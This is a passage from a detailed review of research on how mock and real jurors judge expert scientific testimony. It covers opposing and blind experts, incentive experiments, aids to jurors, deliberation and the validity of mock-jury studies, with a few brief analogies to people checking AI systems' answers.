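An opposing expert should have an advantage over a lawyer, because the expert understands the science and can explain it directly. According to Kovera, experts whom researchers asked to testify against a flawed study identified its flaws. The difficulty is in explaining those flaws to jurors.

Lora Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 with a written transcript of a criminal trial. An expert testified for the defence, and the researchers varied the quality of the research behind the testimony. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss the defence expert's methods, or one who did. Jurors were more likely to convict when the prosecution had an expert. The increase was the same whether or not that expert discussed the methods, and whether or not the defence expert's testimony was valid.

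Kovera attributes this general scepticism to jurors concluding, when they saw experts disagree, that the experts were hired guns and that scientists had not reached a consensus. The first conclusion may be fair, but the second doesn't follow, because lawyers choose which experts to call. If 98 of 100 toxicologists agree, one side can still hire one of the other two, and the jury will see one expert against one. If lawyers oppose good and bad studies alike, an opposing expert's mere appearance is also poor evidence that a study is flawed, as is a lawyer's motion to exclude it.

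In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett (2005) looked for the cause in three studies, which used a sexual harassment trial, research on children's suggestibility and a murder trial. She examined whether jurors' attitudes and the way experts presented their credentials were responsible, then tried changes meant to correct for both. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony. Levett thought her changes might have potential but needed more research.

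Kovera reports in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that jurors did become more sensitive to the quality of the research in a 2015 experiment by Angela Jones and Kovera, when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show them the study's flaws and why each one undermined the conclusion. This fits the earlier evidence that jurors often take in the facts that make a study unreliable without understanding what they imply.

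Defence experts can also weaken evidence that jurors usually trust. In Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett's *Battling to a Draw* (2021), mock jurors considered a case in which the prosecution's examiner had matched a fingerprint to the defendant. One kind of defence expert explained the general risk of error in comparing prints. The other two kinds had examined this print; one found it unsuitable for comparison, and the other concluded that the defendant had not left it. All three made jurors think less of the prosecution's evidence, and the two who had examined the print had the largest effect. The experiment did not test whether jurors discounted false matches more than true ones, so it does not show that the defence experts made jurors more accurate.

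### An experiment with an answer key

Researchers usually can't say which verdict in a mock trial is correct. Boudreau and McCubbins avoided this problem in their 2008 experiments by asking participants to solve maths problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test, instead of reaching a verdict. The 324 participants, all taking undergraduate classes at a large public university, had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and earned nothing if they left the problem blank.

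Before each problem, the researchers picked two participants to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the others "a" or "b", truthfully or not. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other expert had the opposite incentive. Everyone knew both payment rules, but the other participants didn't know which rule applied to which expert.

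Game theory predicts that this testimony will be useless to anyone who can't solve the problem. Someone who hears "a" from one expert and "b" from the other has no way to tell which of them gains from telling the truth. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore compared competition alone with several other arrangements:

- Experts paid a penalty of $15, $5 or $1 whenever they lied.
- The researchers checked both statements, always or half the time, and replaced any false answer with the true one before the participants heard it. In some versions, an expert whom they caught lying also lost $1 or $2.
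- The experts exchanged up to three reasons each, free or for $1 a time, and the participants read a transcript.

With the usual 11 participants, the largest penalty, $15, removed any reason to lie. An expert who fooled everyone would earn $5.50 and one who fooled nobody would lose $5.50, so successful lying was worth at most $11. The $1 penalty was often much smaller than the gain from lying.

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used the same experiments to compare weaker with stronger participants and hard problems with easy ones. A problem counted as hard if fewer than half of the people working alone got it right. The table combines the main estimates from the two articles. Its second column shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the chance of a correct answer, compared with working alone. The other columns show average earnings per problem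 in cents.

| Arrangement | Added chance of a correct answer | Weaker participants | Stronger participants | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | – | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 14 | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 penalty | 56 | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $5 penalty | 50 | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $1 penalty | 51 | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Certain check | 54 | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
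| 50% check | 23 | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| 50% check, $1 penalty | 46 | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 44 | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Paid exchange of reasons | 43 | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

(The estimate of 53 cents exceeds the 50 cents that anyone could earn, because it comes from a linear statistical model.)

The 2008 article's abstract reports that competition improved decisions, but the results section concludes that competition by itself "tends not to help". The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gain runs from just below zero to 28 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 points. Participants apparently assumed that two matching statements must be true, and they were nearly always right, because both experts lied about the same problem only twice. When the statements conflicted,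 participants earned about as much as they would have without experts. Jurors also face conflicting statements, because a jury doesn't have to choose between experts who agree.

The penalties greatly improved decisions, mainly by making the experts honest, so that participants only had to copy the answer. The $15 penalty raised the chance that an expert told the truth by 44 percentage points. The $1 penalty raised it by 41, even though an expert who fooled enough people could still profit after paying it. The certain check worked more directly, because the researchers corrected every false statement.

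Checking only half the time, with no penalty, did not make the experts noticeably more truthful. On hard problems, participants with these experts lost an average of 9 cents, while people working alone earned 2 cents. The participants with experts may have trusted them more because they knew a check was possible, much as some jurors seem to assume that whatever a court admits must be valid. Adding a $1 penalty raised earnings on hard problems to 43 cents.

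### What the exchange of reasons achieved

The exchange of reasons is the arrangement closest to a trial, because only it required participants to judge between conflicting arguments every time. The expert who gained from correct answers always told the truth, and the other always lied. Participants who read their exchange were still 44 points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone. This is direct evidence that lay evaluators can learn from opposing experts even when one is lying.

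Free exchange and the $15 penalty had fairly similar effects on correct answers, but free exchange raised earnings by only about 13 cents per problem, compared with 29 cents for the penalty. One likely reason is that a blank counts as incorrect in the accuracy figures but costs nothing. If reading the arguments encouraged people to answer problems they would have left blank, their wrong answers would have reduced earnings without reducing accuracy. The accuracy and earnings figures come from different statistical models, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

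Hearing experts exchange reasons did not help participants on hard problems, where they earned 12 cents with an exchange and 13 cents with only the experts' answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the arguments were either too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. On easy problems, the exchange raised earnings from 25 cents to 45. These results support Hand's objection more than the economists' models of competition, because the experts' arguments did not help with the hard problems, where people most needed help.

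The 2009 article also concludes that penalties, checks and reasons all closed the gap between weaker and stronger participants. That is fair for the two larger penalties, where the estimated gap was a cent or less, but too strong for the exchange of reasons. In the paid version, stronger participants earned 11 cents more than weaker ones, almost the same as the 12-cent gap under competition alone. The 11-cent gap was not statistically significant, but failing to detect a gap doesn't show that it closed. The weaker participants did improve a great deal, from 7 cents to 24.

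The "unsophisticated" participants were also not very weak. Boudreau and McCubbins split their sample in the middle, so this group included people who had outscored 87% of SAT takers nationally. Most of the group could probably follow an explanation of a school maths problem, whereas most jurors can't follow an explanation of epidemiology.

The arrangements with the largest effects also depended on the researchers' answer key. A court can punish a witness who lies about having run a test, but it can't punish a false opinion about what caused a cancer unless it knows the cause. Similarly, a developer can penalise an AI system for false answers to questions that somebody can check. Exchanging reasons is still possible when nobody can check the answer, but on hard problems it helped no more than competition alone.

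### How being hired changes an expert's opinion

Both experts in these experiments had seen the answer, so every false statement they made was a lie. A real expert can be sincere and still favor the side paying them. Psychologists call this bias adversarial allegiance, and a penalty for lying does nothing to prevent it.

*The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) describes how American lawyers coach their experts towards favourable opinions and keep paying them only while those opinions stay favourable. In a survey it cites, federal judges and lawyers said the most frequent problem with expert testimony was experts becoming advocates for their side. It also cites a study of asbestos lawsuits in which radiologists working for plaintiffs' lawyers reported abnormalities 95.9% of the time. A second panel, which had been working for defence lawyers although the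 study called it independent, found them only 4.5% of the time. Because each group worked for one side, the comparison can't show which was closer to the truth.

It also cannot show whether being hired changed anyone's mind, because the plaintiffs' lawyers may simply have chosen radiologists who already tended to see abnormalities. Daniel Murrie and colleagues separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts used two standard scoring systems to rate how dangerous each offender was. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the lawyers' choice of expert could not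 explain the difference.

Cross-examination about bias does little to correct this. Each side's lawyer can ask the other side's expert about fees, and Robertson and Yokum say the result is typically a zero-sum game.

### Experts who don't know who is paying

Robertson (2010), in *Blind expertise*, argues that hired experts on both sides deprive judges and juries of a clear view of the facts. He proposes hiding the client's identity from the expert, so that the expert can't knowingly favour the client. A litigant would ask an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary would choose a qualified expert and pay for a review of the case.

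Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors from across the United States an online video of a medical malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In some versions, one of the two was a blind expert. The researchers wrote the case so that the doctor was negligent, but only 46% of jurors found negligence when neither expert was blind.

Jurors considered the blind expert more credible, whichever side the expert supported. A blind expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side they supported and moved the damages by more than $100,000. If a juror has a 46% chance of finding negligence, doubling the odds raises it to 63% and halving them lowers it to 30%. The care had in fact been negligent, so a blind expert made jurors more accurate when testifying for the patient and less accurate, by about as much, when testifying for the doctor. The experiment therefore shows only that blinding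 changes whom jurors believe, not that it makes them more accurate overall.

Blinding could still improve real verdicts, because real blind experts would usually support the side that is right rather than a random one. Suppose a blind reviewer judges a doctor's care correctly 80% of the time. If the care was negligent, the patient has an 80% chance of getting a supportive opinion and the doctor has a 20% chance. Jurors who trusted the blind expert would then usually reach the correct verdict.

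That advantage disappears if a litigant can keep commissioning reviews. A doctor who commissioned five independent blind reviews would have a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable opinion and could show the jury only that one. The jury would therefore need to know how many reviews each side had ordered. The benefit also depends on how good the reviewers are, because blinding removes a reason to favour the client but doesn't correct a mistake that most of the profession makes.

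*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the research to deliberating juries and to a criminal trial, still measuring persuasion rather than accuracy. Blind experts again seemed more credible and substantially affected the juries' discussions, although jurors also discussed other facts of the case at length and drew on competing cultural values. In the criminal trial, a blind expert for the defence made a not guilty verdict more likely, but a blind expert for the prosecution had no similar effect.

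### Court-appointed experts and joint testimony

A judge can avoid the problem of hiring by appointing an expert whom neither side has chosen, as Hand proposed in 1901. American judges almost never do this, which Robertson and Yokum attribute to cultural and economic reasons, so there is little opportunity to find out whether such experts make verdicts more accurate.

Robertson thinks court appointment raises legitimate concerns about accuracy. If jurors adopt what a neutral expert tells them, they will be right about the science as often as the expert is. This would be a large improvement if the expert is right 95% of the time and jurors choosing between hired experts are right 60% of the time. But where specialists honestly disagree, the judge's choice of expert could decide the case, and jurors might take the appointment as a sign that the question is settled. The two sides would therefore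 need to keep the right to challenge the appointed expert, which would bring back the problems of cross-examination and opposing testimony.

Some courts in Australia and Canada keep the hired experts but have them work together, an arrangement lawyers call hot tubbing. Kovera explains that the two experts meet without their lawyers before the trial and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. The judge tells the jury what the experts agree on. They then testify side by side about the remaining disputes, question each other, and answer questions from the judge and the lawyers.

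Joint testimony could help jurors because experts who have to defend their opinions to a colleague, with no lawyer present, may drop claims they would have made to a jury. The joint report also narrows the dispute, so jurors have less to understand. But an expert may give way because they are less forceful rather than less correct, and jurors who hear only that the experts agree can't tell which happened. Kovera's laboratory collected data for three studies of whether the procedure reduces allegiance among clinical psychologists, improves jurors' decisions and changes how lawyers choose experts. The analysis was still under way when she summarized the studies, so her summary offers no evidence that joint testimony makes jurors more accurate or even changes whom they believe.

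## Which aids to jurors have a measured effect

Courts can also change what jurors do during a trial, or what they know before it starts. In a traditional American trial, jurors listen in silence, write nothing down and don't discuss the case until the end. *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) traces these rules to an old view of jurors as passive observers who record everything accurately and wait for all the evidence before judging it. Psychologists have found that people remember selectively and start fitting the evidence into a story as they hear it. In 1993 Michael Dann, then a trial judge in Arizona, argued that courts should treat jurors more like students, who learn better when they can take notes and ask questions. Arizona adopted a set of such reforms, and more than half of the states began their own efforts.

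Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested two of these reforms, note-taking and written questions to witnesses, in real trials. They began with 67 trials in Wisconsin. For *Trial Complexity* (1994), they used 75 civil and 85 criminal trials from around the country, randomly assigning whether jurors in each trial could take notes and whether they could ask questions. They gave the participants questionnaires afterwards. Because each jury heard a different case, the results rest mainly on what jurors said about their own memory and understanding.

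Dann and colleagues could test understanding directly, because all their jurors saw the same trial. They recruited 480 people from the jury pool at a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, and formed 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a roughly hour-long video of an armed robbery trial. The prosecution used mitochondrial DNA to link the defendant to hairs from a discarded sweatshirt. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and relatives in the same maternal line normally share it, so a match is weaker evidence than a match of ordinary DNA. The two experts agreed that the samples matched but disagreed about how many other people would match.

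Ten juries had no aids and ten could take notes. Three more groups of ten juries could take notes and had one other aid: written questions, a checklist or a notebook of reference material. The last ten juries had all four aids. Before and after deliberating, jurors answered eight questions about the DNA evidence. Most were true-or-false questions, so guessing would have scored about 4.

### Taking notes

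Lorek et al. (2019) distinguish two ways notes might help jurors. Writing something down makes people process it more deeply, and they can look at the notes later. In the mock trials that Lorek et al. cite, having the notes later did not significantly improve recall, so most of the benefit seems to come from the writing.

Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson (1994), in *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall*, tested note-taking with 128 college students. Those who took notes recalled more of the trial, although the evidence for this was modest. In a later experiment that Dann and colleagues describe, Lynne ForsterLee and Irwin Horowitz used adults eligible for jury service and a complex injury case. Juries with notes were better at recognising facts from the trial and rejecting statements nobody had made in it.

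The field experiments found less benefit from note-taking. In the national one, 87% of the jurors who were allowed to take notes did so, but they reported no better recall than the others. The notes were accurate and the jurors who took them did not dominate deliberations, contrary to opponents' predictions.

In the Delaware experiment, jurors whose only aid was note-taking averaged 5.60 before deliberation and 5.44 after it, while jurors with no aids averaged 5.60 and 5.77. The difference between the groups was not significant. The jurors watched an hour-long video, which puts little strain on memory, so this was a poor test of what notes might do in a three-week trial. But better memory would not help jurors who remember a study's flaws without understanding why they matter, as many seemed to in the planted-flaw experiments.

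### Putting questions to witnesses

In courts that let jurors ask questions, a juror usually writes the question down and passes it to the judge, who discusses it with the lawyers and decides whether to ask it. This should let jurors clear up confusion while the expert is still on the stand. It could also show the lawyers what they have failed to explain.

Jurors who are allowed to ask questions ask few. In the national experiment, they submitted questions in 51 of the 71 trials that allowed them. The Jury Expert gives averages of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial for the two field experiments, or less than one per hour of trial. Jurors who could ask questions felt better informed, but Heuer and Penrod found little evidence that the questions alerted lawyers or judges to particular issues. They found no harmful consequences from either questions or notes, and *Increasing Juror Participation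 in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (Heuer and Penrod, 1996) recommended that courts seriously consider both.

Jurors' questions are mostly about content. Hans describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona in which jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about the expert's credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. In Delaware, the 160 jurors who could ask questions submitted 49. Ten of these were about the FBI database used to estimate how rare the match was, which was a sensible concern.

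Even so, jurors who could take notes and ask questions scored 5.73 after deliberating, about the same as those with no aids. Jurors with more background in mathematics and science were more likely to ask questions. Of those who asked none and gave a reason, 77% saw no need to, and 8% said they did not understand the material well enough. Some of those who saw no need may have missed a problem that a question would have exposed. People who rate a chatbot's answers can ask it as many questions as they like, but they too have to know what to ask. The answers also come from the system they are judging, whereas the Delaware jurors' questions went to four DNA specialists who had not testified.

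### Discussing the case before the end

Arizona lets civil jurors discuss the evidence with each other during the trial. *Speaking rights*, an article on the reform, explains that jurors could then test their tentative judgments against what the rest of the group knows. They would also have less reason to form cliques or talk about the case at home. The obvious danger is that jurors might settle on a verdict too early, even before the defence has called its expert, because the plaintiff goes first.

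Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman (2000), in *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, randomly assigned Arizona civil trials either to allow jurors to discuss the case during the trial or to forbid it. Judges agreed with the juries' verdicts about equally often in both groups. This is some evidence that discussion does no great harm, but agreement with the judge is a crude measure. Discussion could improve jurors' understanding without changing many verdicts, and when the judge and jury disagree, the judge may be wrong.

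In Hans, Hannaford and Munsterman's *The Arizona Jury Reform*, most judges and jurors supported letting jurors discuss the evidence during the trial, while lawyers and litigants were divided. People who had experienced the reform tended to like it more. Its effect on how juries decide remained unclear.

Researchers who filmed Arizona juries found that discussions helped jurors fill gaps in their knowledge, correct misunderstandings and remember the evidence more accurately. But jurors often ignored the rule that everyone must be present, and some announced early which side they favoured. Absent jurors miss any corrections made during the discussion, and jurors who have already taken a side in front of the others may find it harder to change their minds.

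### Notebooks and checklists

The Delaware version of the juror's notebook contained blank paper, both experts' slides, a glossary of DNA terms and a list of witnesses. The checklist was a page and a half of questions that took jurors through the DNA evidence in order: whether they accepted the match as relevant and scientifically sound, which expert's estimate of its rarity they believed, and how likely it was that the hairs came from the defendant.

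After deliberation, jurors with the notebook scored 6.00, those with the checklist 5.90 and those with all four aids 6.14. Each group did significantly better than the jurors who could only take notes. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence? (2006)*, an official summary of the research, reports this result for the notebook, and Hans's review also reports that jurors with notebooks and checklists performed better.

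The aids look much less effective when compared with having no aids. The notebook group scored 0.23 of a question higher than jurors with no aids, the checklist group 0.13 higher and the group with everything 0.37 higher, but none of these differences was significant. Jurors with only notes had the lowest score of any group, so the other aids look better when compared with notes alone. Dann and colleagues reply that the notes group did not score significantly lower than the group with no aids, but a drop too small to be significant can still widen the gap between the notes group and the others.

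The notebook group had also started slightly ahead, at 5.88, and gained 0.12 of a question during deliberation, less than the 0.17 gained by juries with no aids. The notebook may have produced that early lead, but no groups differed significantly before deliberation. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the group with all four aids, which rose from 5.60 to 6.14 even though it happened to include six of the ten jurors who had not finished high school.

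Dann and colleagues also compared every jury that had a notebook with every jury that did not. Those with notebooks did better (p = 0.039), and the checklist's advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). With four aids and several ways of comparing them, one or two such results could easily arise by chance. The effects of the two aids are also hard to separate, because Dann and colleagues say in one passage that only some notebooks contained the checklist, but the official summary lists it among the notebook's contents.

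Only two of the 20 juries given the checklist tried to work through its questions together, as its designers intended, and both gave up about halfway. Individual jurors may still have benefited from reading it. Most references to the notebook during deliberations were to the experts' slides. Dann and colleagues suggest that the checklist and notebook helped more than taking notes and asking questions because they supply guidance, whereas notes and questions depend on the juror's own initiative. If so, an aid's usefulness is limited by what its writer knows, and anyone writing a checklist for an AI system's output would need to know which mistakes to ask about.

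The experiment did not vary the quality of either expert's evidence, and the researchers deliberately made the rest of the case ambiguous. It therefore cannot show whether any aid made jurors more sensitive to bad science or more likely to reach the right verdict.

### Tutorials and judges' instructions

A tutorial teaches jurors the background to a dispute before the rival experts argue about it. Judges in patent cases already receive tutorials, which the two sides usually arrange. Hans reports that a few studies have found that training helps people understand statistics and scientific causation. In a small study she describes, a video about patents from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, greatly increased viewers' knowledge. But the video explained how the patent system works, not the chemistry or engineering in a particular case.

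Some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the patent office's view and might bias jurors. A tutorial on contested science would provoke more serious objections, because someone has to decide what counts as background. In a Roundup trial, even an explanation of how far results in rodents apply to people would help one side.

Learning more about research methods also does not necessarily make jurors better at judging evidence. A juror who has learned what a control group is must still notice that a particular study lacks one. The laypeople in the experiment by Wiechert and colleagues gave replications no extra credit, even after studying a glossary of research terms. A video about forensic science could likewise make jurors more sceptical in general without helping them tell good evidence from bad, so researchers would have to test it with both. Kovera, writing for the Association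 for Psychological Science, says that training laypeople to evaluate research in mock trials has proved difficult. She does not find this surprising, since many doctoral programmes in psychology require semester-long courses in research methods.

Judges' instructions are easier to provide than any tutorial. The instruction on the burden of proof, one of the safeguards named in *Daubert*, sets how sure jurors must be, but it doesn't help them decide whether a study is sound. Jurors may also find it hard to follow. During deliberations in Delaware, 20 of the 60 juries asked 28 questions between them. All but three were about the law or the judge's instructions, and 21 were requests for more explanation of "reasonable doubt".

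A bad answer to such a question can lead to the verdict being overturned. Hans recounts a case about polluted groundwater in which the jury asked the judge to explain a question on the verdict form. The judge's reply was confusing, so the jurors guessed what the question meant and got it wrong. They then gave inconsistent answers, and their decision was overturned. Some scholars favour special verdicts, in which jurors answer a series of specific questions instead of just naming the winner. Most of the people Avani Sood surveyed about criminal trials thought special verdicts would help jurors apply the law, but a survey of opinions can't show whether they do.

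Judges can also instruct jurors on how to deliberate. In Delaware, 21 juries said they were stuck, and Dann, by then a retired judge, encouraged them to keep trying and suggested how. Seven then reached a verdict. All the stuck juries received this instruction, so nobody knows how many would have agreed without it, or whether the jurors who gave way had been wrong.

### When deliberation corrects mistakes and when it spreads them

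Deliberation lets jurors who understand the evidence explain it to those who don't, but it also lets confident jurors persuade the others of something false. If seven people vote on a yes-or-no question without discussing it, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 71% of the time. If a misleading expert lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 29% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the individuals already have. Discussion can do better, but only if somebody has the right answer and can show the others why it is right.

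The Delaware jurors' average score rose by a fifth of a question after they deliberated, from 5.63 to 5.83. According to Hans, jurors with less formal education began with lower scores and gained the most. Better-informed jurors may have taught the others, but jurors who began with high scores also had less room to improve. Every jury deliberated, so we can't rule out that some of the gain came from answering the same questions twice.

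Knowledge was only one influence on who led these discussions. Juries often chose whoever sat at the head of the table or spoke first. Men made up 48% of the jurors but led 63% of the juries. Leaders tended to have higher incomes, had taken more mathematics and science courses than the other jurors, and gave somewhat more accurate definitions of mitochondrial DNA. Jurors may therefore use peripheral cues to choose a leader as well as to decide which expert to believe.

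*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) examined whether deliberation makes jurors pay more attention to content. The researchers formed 32 juries of six students, half of them high and half low in need for cognition, and played them a recorded trial about a man who blamed his colon cancer on PCBs. One expert described a rat study that had a control group, realistic doses and peer review. The opposing expert's study had none of these. The researchers varied which side had the better study and counted a verdict as accurate if it favoured that side.

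In every version, lawyers cross-examined both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating for up to half an hour.

Jurors who had heard about the flaws gave the two experts almost the same rating at first, 4.52 for the stronger and 4.45 for the weaker. After deliberating, they rated the stronger expert 5.07 and the weaker one 3.52, so the gap grew from 0.07 to 1.55 points. Their trust in the stronger expert rose, which shows that they had become more sensitive to quality rather than more sceptical of experts in general. Jurors who had heard only about credentials and fees rated the weaker expert slightly higher at first, 4.88 to 4.64. After deliberating, they rated the stronger expert higher, but by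 only 0.40 points. The lawyer's questions about the flaws seem to have given the first group of juries something useful to discuss.

Salerno and colleagues also conclude that deliberation misled jurors low in need for cognition when nobody had pointed out the flaws. The evidence is weaker here, because the decline in these jurors' accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Accuracy was measured on a 22-point scale that combined each juror's verdict with their confidence in it. Average accuracy rose by about the same amount whether or not the lawyer had mentioned the flaws, from 16.3 to 17.5 in one case and from 15.3 to 16.5 in the other.

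Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About a fifth ran out of time before agreeing, so roughly as many juries reached the wrong verdict as the accurate one. This is hard to reconcile with the individual averages, which imply that most jurors favoured the accurate verdict after deliberating. The credibility ratings are therefore better evidence than the verdicts.

The researchers also recorded and classified what jurors said. Of 1,642 comments about the experts, 80% were about the content of the testimony and 14% were about cues such as credentials and fees. Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to cues were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. The pattern appeared among jurors who already favoured the better expert and had heard the lawyer expose the other's flaws. The more these jurors talked about cues, the more persuasive the rest of their jury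 found them. A juror unmoved by a missing control group may still respond to a remark about how often the expert testifies for companies.

This result comes from only 32 juries and barely reached significance (p = 0.048). Jurors chose what to say, so their comments may not have caused the verdicts. The two experts also had similar credentials and fees, so jurors could find a cue to support either side. In a real trial, the weaker expert might be the one from a famous university, which would give jurors arguing for the wrong verdict the more impressive cues. Deliberation seems able to make jurors more sensitive to content, but a jury may still reach the right verdict partly because the wrong reasons convinced some of its members.

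How a jury organises its discussion may also matter. In Delaware, 39 of the 60 juries voted within two minutes of starting. Eleven of those 39 (28%) never reached a verdict, compared with three of the other 21 (14%). The numbers are small, but Dann and colleagues cite other research linking early votes to deadlock. They also cite studies in which juries that voted first had poorer discussions than juries that began with the evidence. Hans cites two mock jury experiments in which jurors on diverse juries made high-quality contributions more often. She recommends larger juries and unanimous verdicts for similar reasons.

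### Measured gains and jurors' opinions

The table covers only what researchers measured or observed, and leaves out whether jurors thought an aid had helped them. Comprehension scores are out of 8 and come from the Delaware experiment.

| Aid | Best study | Effect on comprehension | Effect on verdict accuracy or sensitivity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Rosenhan and colleagues for recall; Dann and colleagues for understanding | Better recall; no gain in understanding (5.44, against 5.77 with no aids) | Neither study tested it | Moderate for recall in mock trials, weak for understanding |
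| Written questions | Dann and colleagues | No gain (5.73, against 5.77) | Not tested | Moderate that any gain is small in a short trial |
| Discussion during the trial | Hannaford-Agor and colleagues | Films show jurors correcting one another | No difference in how often judges agreed with verdicts | Good design, but a blunt measure |
| Notebook | Dann and colleagues | 6.00; significantly better than notes alone, but not than no aids | Not tested | Weak to moderate; one experiment |
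| Checklist | Dann and colleagues | 5.90; same pattern as the notebook | Not tested | Weak; few juries worked through it |
| Tutorial | Patent video described by Hans | Large gain in knowledge of the patent system | Not shown | Weak; one small study on a different kind of knowledge |
| Judges' instructions | Dann and colleagues, from juries' questions | Many juries wanted "reasonable doubt" explained | Not tested | Weak; no comparison group |
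| Deliberation | Salerno and colleagues for sensitivity; Dann and colleagues for comprehension | Average rose from 5.63 to 5.83 | Clearer preference for the better expert, mainly after a lawyer had explained the flaws | Moderate for sensitivity, weak for verdicts |

Jurors' opinions of the aids were far more favourable. In Delaware, 90% of jurors with notebooks and 69% of those with checklists found them at least somewhat helpful, and 77% of all jurors said that deliberation had helped them understand the experts. In a Massachusetts project, 96% of jurors said the same of taking notes. The Delaware jurors rated the chance to ask questions as the aid that most improved their understanding, although few of them asked any and their scores were no better.

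Jurors can say whether they consulted a notebook, but they can't know how much it helped them understand, because they never sit through the same trial without one. An aid may also make the evidence feel clearer without making their understanding more accurate. Courts may reasonably want jurors to feel involved and satisfied, and notes and questions seem to do little harm. But in the Delaware experiment, the notebook and the checklist were the only single aids with any measured advantage, and a court that chose its aids by asking jurors what had helped them understand would have put written questions first.

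## Whether mock-jury results hold in real trials

Most of the people in these experiments knew that no real case depended on their verdict. It is hard to test whether jury experiments have external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the experiment. Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, explains that legal and institutional hurdles make it almost impossible to study live criminal deliberations. Every indirect method is open to criticism, and some of the best-known recent research programmes have reached opposing conclusions.

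### What a simulation leaves out

Courts summon jurors from lists of voters and licensed drivers, but mock jurors are often students or people who answer online surveys for money. They also tend to read about a trial instead of watching one. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, counted 113 simulations in the first 20 years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior*. Of these, 65% used students as jurors, 55% presented the trial in writing, and only two used live actors. Over those years, students became more common and video slightly less common.

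Many simulations end before deliberation, so participants can't correct each other's mistakes. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* (2025), which also left out deliberation, cites research in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds while deliberating. But one or two changed votes can decide a verdict that must be unanimous. Deliberation can also change how jurors weigh the evidence, as it did with the exculpatory evidence in Schweitzer's filmed trials.

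Mock jurors' verdicts also have no real consequences. *Guilty or Not Guilty?* describes three experiments that compared people who thought their decision had real consequences with people who knew it was hypothetical. Those who thought the consequences were real returned more guilty verdicts in all three experiments, and in the third they remembered more of the evidence about what had happened. Real jurors may therefore pay closer attention than mock jurors.

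A short summary also makes the detail researchers vary more noticeable. The expert's famous university might be one of 30 facts in a two-page summary. In a three-week trial, jurors hear it once among thousands of details, although a lawyer may remind them of it in closing arguments.

### Comparing students with the public and paper with video

Bornstein found 26 studies that gave the same case to students and to other adults. The two groups reached different verdicts in only five. When they differed, students were usually more lenient towards criminal defendants and more generous to people suing for damages.

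Five is still more than chance would easily explain. If the groups never really differed and each study ran one test at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one or two of the 26 studies to find a difference, and the probability of five or more finding one would be only about 1%. Some studies ran several tests, which makes chance findings more likely, but students probably do judge some cases differently.

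For research on experts, a difference in how often students and other adults convict matters less than a difference in how they respond to the evidence. Suppose a famous expert raises the conviction rate from 40% to 50% among students and from 50% to 60% among other adults. An experiment on students would still measure the effect of fame correctly, even though students convict less often. In 24 of the 26 studies, Bornstein found no report of students responding differently from other adults to whatever the researchers varied. This is only moderately reassuring, because detecting a difference in response takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large difference in verdicts.

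In one of the exceptions, which involved eyewitnesses, experienced jurors gave more weight than students to whether the witness had searched through police photographs and whether the criminal had carried a weapon. The two groups responded alike to eight other factors, including the witness's confidence.

*Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* reports that a 2017 meta-analysis by Bornstein and colleagues found negligible differences between student and community samples in both criminal and civil cases. This supports Bornstein's earlier conclusion.

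Even when students and more representative samples differ little on average, they can differ more in how they respond to experts. In one comparison, students scored higher than a representative sample on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, while the representative sample was more persuaded by an expert's clinical testimony. If students in other experiments also score higher than jurors do, they may be better at noticing a missing control group, as jurors high in need for cognition were in McAuliff's experiment. But in research on whether to confine a sex offender, a more representative sample, unlike undergraduates, responded differently to an expert's clinical judgment than to a statistical estimate of risk. A student sample could therefore make jurors look either better or worse at judging experts than they are.

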